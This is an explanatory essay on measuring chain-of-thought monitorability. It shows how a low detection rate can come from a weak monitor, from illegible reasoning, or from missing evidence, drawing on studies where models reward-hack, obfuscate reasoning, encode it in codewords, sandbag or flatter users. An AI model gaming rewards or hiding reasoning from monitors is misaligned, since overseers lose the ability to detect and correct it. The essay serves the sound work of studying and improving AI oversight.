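# Separating monitor weakness from reasoning illegibility in monitorability measurements

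## What a detection rate measures

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer or act. The text they write while doing so is called a chain of thought (CoT). On hard problems it serves as working memory, holding intermediate results for later steps. Most of it is still ordinary human language, and some of it reveals misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, gives examples from models that were misbehaving at the time: "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage", "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

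Anyone who can see the text can check on the model by reading it. A monitor is a person or, much more often, a second model that reads all or part of a transcript and judges whether a specified behaviour occurred, such as cheating on a test or obeying an instruction planted in a web page. When the monitor flags a transcript, the developer can block the action, replace it with a safer one, or look at the case more closely.

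To find out how well this works, researchers need runs in which they already know what happened. The usual experiment has a model misbehave in some runs and behave in others, labels each run by some means that doesn't rely on the monitor, hands the transcripts to the monitor, and reports the share of the bad runs that the monitor caught. A recent example comes from two researchers at Columbia University. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models by reinforcement learning on rewards that contradicted the task:

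- In a writing task the prompt set a word limit, and only answers over the limit earned the reward.
- In a judging task the model scored pairs of responses that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured whichever response came from Google's Gemini.
- In a coding task the reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

A program can count words or run tests, so labeling the runs required no guesses about motives. After training, the models cheated in at least 93% of runs on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the third. The monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, saw the task and the chain of thought and flagged 18% of the cheating runs on average.

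It is natural to take that 18% as a fact about the trained models. It is at least partly a fact about gpt-5.6-luna.

### The terms

The detection rate is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. If a model cheats in 100 runs and the monitor flags 60 of them, the detection rate is 60%. Papers also call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that the monitor flags. If it flags 10 of 200 honest runs, the false positive rate is 5%. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Many papers use the complement of the false positive rate, the true negative rate (95% in the example), and multiply it by the detection rate to get a single score.

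Legibility is whether a specified group of readers can follow the written reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the output. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score each from 0 to 4 and give examples using a question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that reads "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from. A complete derivation in German, in reply to the English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

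The German example also shows how much monitorability depends on the reader. Emmons and colleagues assume that the reader is the person who wrote the prompt, working without tools. A monitor that reads German as easily as English would have no trouble reading the same trace. They accept this, and describe monitorability by a human as a lower bound on monitorability in general.

Obfuscation is reasoning text that hides evidence of a behaviour the model carried out. In Yan and Hewitt's writing task, some answers ran to three times the word limit while the chain of thought dwelt on staying within it. Such a trace can be perfectly legible. Obfuscation in this sense doesn't imply a plan to deceive. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for but still learn to produce what earns reward.

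### Monitorability belongs to a pair

Emmons and colleagues define monitorability as whether a monitor can use the chain of thought to determine if the model is taking dangerous actions. They note that this "depends on the monitor in question". The same transcript may be monitorable to a strong model with a good brief but unmonitorable to a weak one with a vague brief. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a paper on finding errors in models' physics reasoning, builds its experiment on this dependence. It keeps each reasoning trace fixed and varies only whether the monitor sees the reference answer, so any difference in the errors found has to come from the monitor's side.

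In practice, people often describe a detection rate as a property of the model and leave out the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model with a reported drop in monitorability, defines the term by what a monitor can infer and attributes some score differences to the monitor's mistakes. Yet the card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also states that the recall rate of a CoT-only monitor "measures the CoT monitorability of the model". This shorthand is convenient, but it can mislead when the monitor changes or when someone asks why the rate is low.

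*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats monitoring as a series of five conditions: the chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning; it must be in readable human language; it must reflect the computation that the model performed; the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour; and reading the text must add something beyond watching the actions alone. The paper's table lists "weak monitor" as a failure of the fourth condition, separate from any defect in the text. But a failure of any of the first three conditions can also lower the detection rate, so a drop in the rate does not show which condition failed.

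### One number, two unknowns

A very simple model is enough to show the difficulty. Let r, the readable share, be the share of true cases whose text holds evidence that a fully capable reader could recover. Let c, the catch rate, be the share of those readable cases that a particular monitor flags. The detection rate D is then

D = r × c

A study could report a detection rate of D = 60% in two different situations. In case A, every trace is readable (r = 100%) and the monitor catches 60% of them. In case B, only 60% of the traces are readable (r = 60%) and the monitor catches all of those. A reader who saw only D could not tell which case produced it. A second monitor that catches 90% of readable cases would have a detection rate of 90% on the transcripts from case A and 54% on those from case B.

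| | Readable share r | Original monitor's c | Original monitor reports | A monitor with c = 90% reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 100% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Case B | 60% | 100% | 60% | 54% |

In case A, the model appears to have become far more transparent, although it has not changed. In case B, the detection rate falls a little because the new monitor is slightly worse than the perfect one it replaced. No monitor could raise the rate in case B much above 60%.

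A single detection rate D sets a lower bound on r, because c cannot exceed 100%. If D is 95%, at least 95% of the true cases were readable, however weak the monitor, but if D is 18%, r could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. High detection rates are therefore good evidence about the model, while low ones, which people cite when they report obfuscation, are poor evidence. Narrowing the range for r requires a second measurement, and the obvious candidate is a separate estimate of c from transcripts known to contain plain evidence.

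The model assumes that the monitor never flags an unreadable case, but a real monitor will flag some by chance. If it flags them at its false positive rate f, the formula becomes D = r × c + (1 − r) × f. With f at 5%, case B reports 62% instead of 60%, and the lower bound that D places on r falls slightly. With f at 50%, the detection rate would be nearly useless as a guide to r. The model also treats evidence as either present or absent. In real traces it ranges from an outright confession to a faint hint, so c depends on how plainly the text is written as well as on the monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more careful treatment that measures a practical monitor against an ideal one. The simpler model is still useful for deciding what a reported percentage can support.

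### What each diagnosis calls for

In case A, the transcripts already contain everything the monitor needs, so the remedy is to improve the monitor with a stronger model, clearer instructions, more context, or more time to reason. The monitored model does not need to change, and it would be a mistake to call its reasoning obfuscated. In case B, these improvements do not help because the transcripts are missing some of the reasoning. The developer has to change the model or its training so that the missing reasoning returns to the text, or find evidence outside the chain of thought.

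Yan and Hewitt's experiment looks more like case B, and it is useful because they tried both remedies. They also scored the transcripts with a weaker monitor, gpt-4.1-mini. The stronger monitor raised their two composite scores (each a detection rate multiplied by a true negative rate, from 0 to 1) by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. All of that gain came from the writing and coding tasks, where some traces contained evidence, such as a list of topics too long for the word limit or a draft of the faulty program. On the judging task, where the traces rarely mentioned the preference for Gemini, the stronger monitor caught no more than the weaker one.

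Yan and Hewitt then changed the training. Another model looked at outputs and rewards from the original training run and described what the reward seemed to favour. They trained fresh copies of the models with that description in the prompt for half of the sampled runs. They updated the models as if the description had not been there, so that the models learned to mention the real objective unprompted. The new chains of thought contained sentences like "We need to produce buggy solution", and the same monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%.

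A jump of that size with the monitor held fixed is strong evidence that the text had been the main obstacle. The original 18% is still not a clean measurement of r, because the monitor's catch rate was presumably below 85% on the original traces, where the evidence was faint or absent, than on retrained traces that state the cheating outright. If every retrained trace was readable, then c was 85%, and applying that figure to the original traces gives a readable share of about 21% (0.18 divided by 0.85). A lower catch rate would give a higher share. The original models therefore belong somewhere near case B on the judging task and somewhere between the two cases on the others, a difference that an average over all three tasks hides. Retraining also increased false positives on the judging task, where the monitor flagged more of the control models, which Yan and Hewitt had trained on the correct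 reward and which had done nothing wrong.

### Why developers measure it

Developers of these models want to measure monitorability because they treat monitoring as an extra layer of protection and could lose it without noticing. Changes in training can make the reasoning unreadable, and some new architectures let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results in system cards, the safety documents released with a model, and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. If monitorability drops during a training run, for instance, the developer might return to an earlier checkpoint. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests giving up a small gain in capability if it would make the chain of thought much less legible. The scores can also provide evidence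 that a new design is about as easy to monitor as an existing one. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports similar monitorability for a model that generates text by diffusion, refining whole blocks at a time, and its conventional sibling Gemma. Davies and Bearman add that if companies publish their results, each may be more willing to accept the disadvantages of keeping its models readable because it can see that its competitors are doing the same.

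Nearly all of these are decisions about the model, and they make sense only if the score reflects r. A company that discards a training run because of a case A result has made an expensive mistake, because the fault was in the monitor. The opposite error, overlooking a real drop in r, is harder to spot. Suppose that between two releases the readable share falls from 100% to 70%, while the company upgrades its monitor and the catch rate rises from 60% to 90%. The detection rate then rises from 60% to 63%, and the company reports a slight improvement in monitorability in its system card, even though the model now leaves no usable evidence in 30% of cases.

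## The different causes of a missed detection

When a monitor fails to flag a run labelled as misbehaviour, the problem may be in the label, the monitor or the text. The table divides these three sources into six causes, listed in the order an investigator should rule them out.

| | Cause of the miss | Example | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The label is wrong | A program fails a hidden test because of an honest bug, and the automatic check records a cheat | A person who reads the output finds no misbehaviour |
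| 2 | The threshold is too high | The monitor gives a plain cheat 6 out of 10, and the cut-off is 7 | The missed cases score well above the clean ones |
| 3 | The monitor had poor instructions | A monitor told only to look for "unsafe" conduct passes a hard-coded answer | One sentence naming the behaviour recovers the miss |
| 4 | The monitor lacks the capability | A small model loses its way in a long proof and accepts the conclusion | A stronger monitor with the same instructions finds the evidence in the same transcript |
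| 5 | The evidence is present but unreadable | The model writes "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails | The model can use its own text, while an equally capable reader without the code cannot |
| 6 | The evidence is absent from the text | The reasoning describes a general solution, and the program returns fixed answers to the two visible tests | Strong readers follow every sentence and still predict the wrong behaviour |

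The order of the checks matters because an earlier cause can look like a later one. If an honest bug is mislabeled as a hack, the model's reasoning contains no hint of cheating because the model wasn't cheating. The case looks exactly like one where the model cheated but its reasoning contains no evidence of it, and a better monitor wouldn't expose the mistake. In their coding experiment, Anwar and colleagues count a program as a hack if it passes the tests shown to the model but fails a held-out one, and an ordinary bug could meet that definition too. The early checks also take little work, since they only require reading a sample of outputs, recomputing the flags from saved scores, or editing a prompt, and none of this involves the monitored model.

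Poor instructions are easy to mistake for a lack of capability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave nine models short exchanges in which a customer asks for a detail from their own records and an assistant states a value. In some exchanges, the value had leaked from another customer's records. In the most blatant leaks, the value was the wrong type for the field, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checks whether the value fits the field classified these exchanges perfectly, while the models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the true negative rate), where guessing gives 50%.

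Xu then added one sentence to the prompt, asking whether the stated value was of the right kind for the field. Across the seven models that Xu tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. From the first result alone, a reader might have concluded that these models can't recognise a blood type. The remaining 16 points are unexplained, and capability may account for some of them. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind current ones, so the percentages may not carry over to today's monitors.

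Unreadable and absent evidence both leave the monitor with nothing it can use, but they are different failures. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists them separately: a model might write no reasoning at all, or it might encode the reasoning it writes. Strange wording is a poor guide to which has happened. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that hidden content can look entirely normal, while odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. (Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.)

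A low coverage score doesn't establish the cause of a missed detection either. After training on task reward alone, Anwar and colleagues' models scored 4.0 out of 4 for legibility and about 1 for coverage, both on a coding task and on translating mathematics into the formal language Lean. Yet the monitor was right 92% of the time on the coding task and 16% of the time on the Lean task. In one short coding trace, the model openly proposed to "hardcode the results", which was strong evidence of cheating even though the trace covered little of the problem.

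In the formula D = r × c, a high threshold, poor instructions and a weak monitor all lower the catch rate c, while absent evidence lowers the readable share r. A wrong label makes the count of true cases wrong before the formula is applied. Unreadable evidence can lower either r or c, depending on what the "fully capable reader" in the definition of r can read. A single miss can also have several causes, such as vague instructions and a faint hint.

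### The best possible monitor

Anwar and colleagues begin their comparison of practical and ideal monitors with a prompt X, a chain of thought Z, an output O and an attribute Y that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The model writes Z in response to X, then produces O from both. Y depends only on X and O. Here, π(O | X, Z) is the probability that the model produces O after writing Z, and g(Y | X, O) is the true rule that decides whether an output has the attribute.

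The best possible monitor sees the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output. It knows π and g exactly, so it can average the verdict of g over every output that might follow:

m\*(Y | X, Z) = the average of g(Y | X, O) over outputs O drawn from π(O | X, Z)

Suppose that, after a given chain of thought, the model writes a cheating program 80% of the time. The best monitor estimates an 80% probability of cheating, predicts cheating, and is wrong in 20% of such cases. No monitor could avoid these errors, because the chain of thought does not determine which program the model writes.

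Not seeing the output hurts the ideal monitor only to the extent that the chain of thought leaves several outputs possible and the attribute differs between them. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a trace that describes a correct recursive algorithm when the question is whether the program will overflow the stack. The answer may depend on a detail the model settles only as it writes the code, such as whether a function copies a large matrix each time it runs. A monitor is more likely to detect properties of the overall plan, because models tend to write the plan down.

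A chain of thought can also matter a great deal to the output and still be useless for monitoring. Anwar and colleagues prove this using mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The information that Z carries about the output splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The first term on the right concerns the attribute, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If a trace shows which algorithm the program will use but contains no information about whether it will cheat, all of the trace's information is in the second term. A monitor may therefore learn nothing about the attribute from a chain of thought, even when the model needed it to solve the task.

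They also calculate how much information a given accuracy requires. If yes and no are equally likely given the prompt, the chain of thought must supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%. A high accuracy therefore implies a minimum amount of information in the text, much as a high detection rate implies a minimum value of r.

### How far a practical monitor can fall short

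A real monitor doesn't have access to π or g. The theory replaces π with q, the monitor's estimate of what the model will output after writing this text, and g with v, the monitor's own judgement of whether an output has the attribute. The monitor then averages v over the outputs that q predicts. A language model acting as a monitor doesn't literally carry out these steps, but we can use them to describe where its errors come from.

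Let ε be the average distance between the best monitor's probabilities and the practical monitor's. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another, with natural logarithms and hence in units called nats. It is zero when the two monitors always agree. Anwar and colleagues prove that

accuracy of the best monitor − accuracy of the practical monitor ≤ √(2ε)

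The proof starts with a single transcript, where the accuracy lost by following the practical monitor is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most the square root of twice the divergence. The bound follows from averaging over transcripts and moving the average inside the square root, which can only increase the result.

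With ε = 0.02 nats, √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, so the practical monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the best monitor's. If the best monitor is right 90% of the time, the practical monitor is right at least 70% of the time. At ε = 0.5, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it places no limit on the accuracy gap.

Anwar and colleagues then show that ε is no larger than the sum of two errors:

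ε ≤ information gap + elicitation error

The information gap is the average divergence between π and q. It is large when the monitor can't predict from the text what the model will do, for example because it lacks the information that "Sun" stands for heads. The elicitation error is the average divergence between g and v over the outputs the model actually produces. It is large when the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even if it were given the output, perhaps because it was never given the rule that returning fixed answers to the visible tests counts as cheating.

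Researchers can shrink the information gap by choosing a monitor that better predicts the monitored model, or by training one on examples of that model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. They can reduce the elicitation error with the usual methods for strengthening a monitor. Anwar and colleagues expect the elicitation error to be the larger error for current models, which are still poor at encoding their reasoning. They cite monitors that accepted misleading rationalisations or followed instructions planted in the text. Their judgement is based on known failures, as they did not measure either error.

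The six causes map only roughly onto this scheme. Poor instructions raise the elicitation error, and unreadable evidence widens the information gap. A lack of capability can do both, because a weak monitor may fail to follow the reasoning and also misjudge the result. Absent evidence is not part of ε, because it lowers the accuracy of even the best monitor. The theory does not model the other two causes, label errors and a badly chosen threshold. It takes the true labels as given and assumes each monitor chooses the likelier answer, which fixes the threshold at 50% for a yes-or-no question.

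### A model as its own monitor

If the monitor uses the monitored model itself to predict outputs, q and π are the same distribution, so the divergence between them is zero and the information gap disappears. The model's own continuation of the text already takes into account any private code it uses. Anwar and colleagues offer this as the explanation for Stickland and Korbak's finding that a model trained to write obfuscated reasoning was its own best monitor.

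Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher and asked other models to extract a secret from the text. Those based on GPT-4.1 recovered more than those based on GPT-5, a stronger model. Being based on the same model as the writer may have helped more than general ability, though the researchers also suggest that stricter guardrails may have limited GPT-5's performance.

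The proof may not apply in a measurement, because it requires the monitor to predict the output exactly as the model would produce it, and the same model may predict something else when its prompt contains a monitor's instructions. Elicitation error also remains, since a model could predict exactly which program it is about to write and still fail to identify anything wrong with it.

### Why the bounds cannot divide up the misses

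Estimates of the two errors don't show what fraction of the misses came from the information gap. The theory only gives an upper bound on the damage each error could do, and the actual damage may be smaller.

The same divergence ε can lower accuracy by 20 percentage points or leave it unchanged. Suppose the true probability of cheating is 60% on every transcript, and the practical monitor estimates it at just under 50%. The divergence is about 0.02. The best monitor predicts cheating and is right 60% of the time, while the practical one predicts honesty and is right 40% of the time. If the true probability is instead 90% and the practical monitor estimates 83%, the divergence is again about 0.02, but both monitors predict cheating every time and are equally accurate.

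The separate shares don't sum to the combined total either. If the information gap is 0.015 and the elicitation error is 0.005, the bound for both together is 20 points, but the separate bounds are 17 and 10 points, which sum to 27. The errors can even cancel. A monitor that wrongly expects an honest program, and wrongly regards that kind of program as a cheat, reaches the right answer.

The bound is also on accuracy, which combines misses with false alarms. When only 10% of transcripts are true cases, a monitor that flags nothing detects none of them but is still 90% accurate, 10 points below a perfect monitor.

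The theory still helps us decide which experiments to run, because it identifies two factors to vary on the monitor's side and one on the model's. Measuring how much each factor contributed to a set of observed misses requires interventions that change one factor while holding the others fixed.

### Readable to whom?

One objection to separating monitor weakness from illegibility is that a text is unreadable only relative to some reader. Anyone with the key can read a cipher, and a specialist can follow a terse proof. On this view, "illegible reasoning" and "weak monitor" are two names for the same mismatch between a writer and a reader, and the choice of name is arbitrary.

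Classical information theory makes the objection stronger. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the general point that if readers may apply any function, two representations that can be converted into each other without loss are equally useful. For an unlimited reader, enciphered reasoning is therefore as good as plain reasoning. Legibility differs only for limited readers, and the differences depend on their limits.

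Xu and colleagues respond by building the reader into the definition. Let V be a class of observers, meaning a set of prediction methods that a reader is able to use. Let H(Y | X) be the smallest average prediction error that any method in V can achieve from the prompt alone, and H(Y | X, Z) the smallest it can achieve from the prompt and the chain of thought. The error is the logarithmic kind, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The information in Z about Y that V can use is then

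I_V(Z → Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

If V contains every possible method, this reduces to Shannon's measure. For a smaller class, the two can differ enormously. Computation can also create usable information, though not Shannon information. Decrypting a message, for example, adds no Shannon information but may let an ordinary reader learn everything the message says. This explains how a monitor can do better with the reasoning than with the finished output, even though the output is enough to determine the answer. Anwar and colleagues observe that the reasoning may explicitly state features that a limited monitor would struggle to extract from the output alone.

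Legibility depends on the reader, so the investigator has to name a class of readers before measuring it. Emmons and colleagues chose the person who wrote the prompt, working unaided. Davies and Bearman propose a disclosure standard with a similar reader, a person with the user's language abilities and no outside help. Under their standard, a model does the grading, and its scores are calibrated against human ratings. A missed detection is then due to illegibility if nobody in the chosen class could have recovered the evidence from the text, and to monitor weakness if someone in the class could have.

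Suppose that in 100 cheating runs, 50 chains of thought reveal the cheat in English, 30 reveal it in French and 20 never mention it. A monitor that reads only English flags 45 of the runs.

| Stated class of readers | Readable share r | Catch rate c | Detection rate D |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who read English | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| People who read English and French | 80% | 56% | 45% |

Both rows are correct, and they contradict each other only if we don't specify who is reading the reasoning. Published figures are often easy to misread in a similar way. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence of legibility but define the term differently, so one company's legibility score can't be compared directly with another's.

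The class of readers has to be specified by more than their language. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues define a steganographic gap as the usable information a text holds for its writer minus the amount it holds for another reader of similar ability. They trained models to track a series of coin flips in codewords. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Given the same texts from the second model, a reader who knew none of the codewords missed 92% of the information that the model itself could use, while a reader who knew only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29%.

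The gap also shrank when the researchers gave two untrained readers more tokens to reason about the "Sun" and "Moon" traces, and the readers more often worked out the code explicitly. The objection is hardest to answer here, because the boundary between unreadable text and a weak monitor moved with the token budget, even though the text and the reading model stayed the same.

What the reader is asked to find also matters. The researchers enciphered the words in some reasoning traces but left the numbers alone. Readers could still use the numbers to predict the answer, so the gap for that task stayed near zero, but the gap for spotting inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" rose sharply. A full description of the reader therefore includes what it knows, how long it may think and what it is looking for.

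Usable information measures a reader's gain from a text, so a weak reader can score higher than a strong one if it does worse without the text. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained more from lightly enciphered traces than the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote them gained from the plain versions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual transcripts, where the gain can be negative. A negative value means the reader would have done better to ignore the text, as might happen with a misleading chain of thought. Studies that report gains should also report the reader's final accuracy.

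Specifying the reader limits claims such as "this model's reasoning is illegible" to a class of readers at a particular time, and better readers can overturn them. This limitation is acceptable for most safety decisions, because a developer needs to know what the available overseers can read.

### When one transcript is not enough

Everything so far assumes that a strong enough reader could find any evidence the transcript contains. Xu argues that some failures never appear in any single transcript because they consist of a difference between two runs. For example, a model flatters its users if its verdict would have changed had the user taken the other side, and one conversation in which the model agrees with a user, correctly or not, can't show that.

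The argument rests on a ceiling. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean runs and P₁ the distribution from violating runs. The total variation distance TV between them is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For any monitor that reads one transcript, whatever its capability,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

When TV is 0, no monitor can beat guessing. The mathematics is classical, and Xu's contribution is a set of tests in which TV is known exactly. These allow a monitor's shortfall from 100% to be divided into three parts with an equation instead of a bound. No reader could avoid the irreducible part, the knowledge part comes from facts the monitor had no way to know, and the utilisation part comes from signals it could have used but didn't. Defining the knowledge part requires specifying a class of monitors, which also answers the objection about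 legibility.

The customer-records experiment had three versions that isolate these parts:

| How the leaked value differs from a legitimate one | Ceiling | Models' average | Irreducible | Knowledge | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't: both come at random from the same list | 50% | about 50% | 50 points | 0 | about 0 |
| It is one particular entry on that list, known only to the experimenter | 100% | 49.8% | 0 | 50 points | about 0 |
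| It is the wrong kind of value for the field | 100% | 60.9% | 0 | 0 | 39 points |

The models did almost equally badly in the first two versions, but for different reasons, which a detection rate would not have distinguished. The first version also checked the effect of the added instruction. That sentence raised scores on the wrong-kind leaks but left scores on the first version at chance (50.3% without it, 49.2% with it), as it should have if the transcripts contained nothing to find.

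A second run can provide evidence that a single transcript lacks. Xu repeated the same request with the other customer's data changed, then gave the monitor both results and an explicit rule for comparing them. Balanced accuracy rose to 90.0%, compared with 65.8% when the monitor had both results but no rule. When the monitor had to imagine the second run, balanced accuracy stayed at 50.4%, and the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. On a test of flattery, models again performed at chance with a single transcript. Two runs with a rule raised their average to 83.9%, although individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

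Xu's evidence comes from synthetic data on flattery and leaks between customers. It extends to sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and to changed behaviour under observation only by analogy. The main transcripts were also short exchanges with no chain of thought. This matters because, although the ceiling applies to any single record, a chain of thought can raise it. If a model that underperforms on purpose writes that it is doing so, its transcripts no longer look like those of a model that failed, and TV is above zero. Sandbagging is invisible in a single transcript only when the reasoning gives no clue to it.

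An investigator can't determine whether a monitor had enough evidence by asking it. Xu offered models a "cannot verify" answer on cases where the transcript could not settle the question, and they chose it 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean exchanges.

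## Checking labels and choosing which cases to count

A missed detection is evidence of a weak monitor or illegible reasoning only if the behaviour occurred. Suppose an automatic check labels 100 runs as cheating, but 20 of them are honest. A monitor that catches 80% of real cheating and flags 5% of honest runs will flag 64 of the 80 real cases and one of the 20 mislabelled runs, so its reported detection rate will be 65%. A perfect monitor's reported rate would be 80%, because it would not flag the 20 honest runs.

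Researchers have three main ways to find out what happened in a run. They can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes, set problems with few known solution paths, or set tasks whose outcome reveals the behaviour. OpenAI uses all three in its evaluation suite and calls them intervention, process and outcome-property evaluations. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the suite's datasets in April, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. That August, researchers who had worked with the released material published a critique identifying a characteristic label error in each type of evaluation.

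| How the label arises | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt changes and the answer follows | A hint makes one answer more common | Some runs would have given that answer anyway |
| The problem has few solution paths | A correct answer implies that the model worked through a known sequence | The model finds a valid path that nobody listed |
| The outcome reveals the behaviour | A program passes tests that no honest program should pass | An honest program passes |

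### Changing the prompt

The critics illustrate the first method with a multiple-choice question. The model answers it many times with a hint in the prompt that suggests the answer is B, and many times without the hint.

| Answer | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

In 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B. About 30 would have ended in B without it, so the hint accounts for at least 30 of the 60. Nobody can say which 30. If p₁ is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint and p₀ the rate without it, the share attributable to the hint is at least

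a = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%

The true share may be higher than the formula's estimate. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reaches the right diagnosis when it has a certain laboratory value and reaches it half the time without that value. The formula gives 50%, but the answers would look the same whether the model relied on the value every time it was available or only half the time.

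Bürger and colleagues explain why individual runs can't be reliably labeled by repeating each one without the hint and checking whether the answer flips. Models sample their words partly at random, so an answer can flip by chance. Removing the randomness, or reusing the same random seed, doesn't help, because a small change in the prompt can change the text that follows even when the model treats the hint as irrelevant. The test could even give opposite labels to two runs with identical chains of thought.

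OpenAI's method therefore scores the monitor on the whole group of hinted answers. The monitor's detection score is F / a, capped at 100%, where F is the share of these answers that it flags. In the example, a monitor that flags any 30 of the 60 answers scores 100%.

That gives the monitor a lot of benefit of the doubt. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that the detection rate on answers the hint really caused lies between two bounds:

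(F + a − 1) / a (or zero, if this is negative) ≤ true detection rate ≤ F / a (or 100%, if this is higher)

With F and a both at 50%, the bounds are 0% and 100%, because the 30 flags could all fall on answers that the hint caused or all on answers that the model would have given anyway. If the monitor flags 48 of the 60 answers, the lower bound rises to 60%. The two bounds meet when the model would never give the hinted answer without the hint, which is a good reason to hint at answers it would hardly ever choose.

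The gap can affect conclusions about training. On one task, after Fu and colleagues retrained a small Qwen model, a score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points while the same score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22. These results don't show whether the monitor got better or worse at catching the answers that mattered.

Clean cases are hard to label too. When a model sees the hint and answers C, the hint may still have influenced it, by making it less likely to choose B or more likely to choose C. Runs without the hint are certainly free of its influence, but a monitor could classify those correctly just by checking whether the text mentions a hint. For these reasons, Bürger and colleagues report no false positive rate.

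### How few problems survive

When a hint has almost no effect, the score becomes meaningless. If the hint raises the share of runs that give the hinted answer from 30% to 31%, the monitor needs to flag only one in 31 of those answers to get a perfect score. Guan and colleagues therefore keep only the problems on which the hint has a clear effect. They run the model 30 times on each problem with the hint and 30 times without, use 60% of the runs to decide whether to keep the problem, and calculate the score from the other 40%. To keep a problem, they require the measured effect to exceed 1.96 times its standard error. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, they don't report a score.

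Splitting the runs prevents a selection error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's use of the procedure, explains that scoring the same runs that qualified a problem would favour problems whose effect was exaggerated by chance.

OpenAI's earlier rule kept every problem on which the hint appeared to have any positive effect. Under that rule, the sandbagging evaluation showed a misleading fall in monitorability at later steps of one training run. By then, the prompts meant to induce deliberate underperformance had almost stopped working. The model was often just getting the answer wrong, and the monitor was penalized for missing sandbagging that hadn't happened. When the researchers read samples from before and after the fall, they found that many of the later wrong answers were not the ones the prompt had suggested. Under the new rule, too few problems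 qualify from about step 600 onwards, and the apparent fall disappears from the results.

The stricter filter leaves little data. The critics ran the hint evaluation on three sets of mathematics and science questions with three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. On average, these shares of the problems survived:

| Dataset | Problems | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
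|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 90 | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| GPQA | 445 | 17% | 16% | 16% |
| MATH | 500 | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The averages come from 100 random resamplings of the runs, and the selected problems varied between resamplings. On MATH, only two to six of the 500 problems, depending on the model, qualified every time. With average shares this far below 10%, OpenAI's rule would normally prevent reporting a MATH score for any of the three models.

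Small samples make each score noisy, and scores are also hard to compare between models. Each model is scored only on the problems where the hint sways it, so two models' "AIME scores" may come from largely different problems. Stronger hints would leave more problems to score, but a hint that works well on one model may have little effect on another.

Fu and colleagues deal with this by comparing the original and retrained versions of a model only on problems that qualify for both. This is the right comparison, but it shrinks the sample further. If 20% of the 90 AIME problems qualified for each model and the two selections were unrelated, about four problems would qualify for both.

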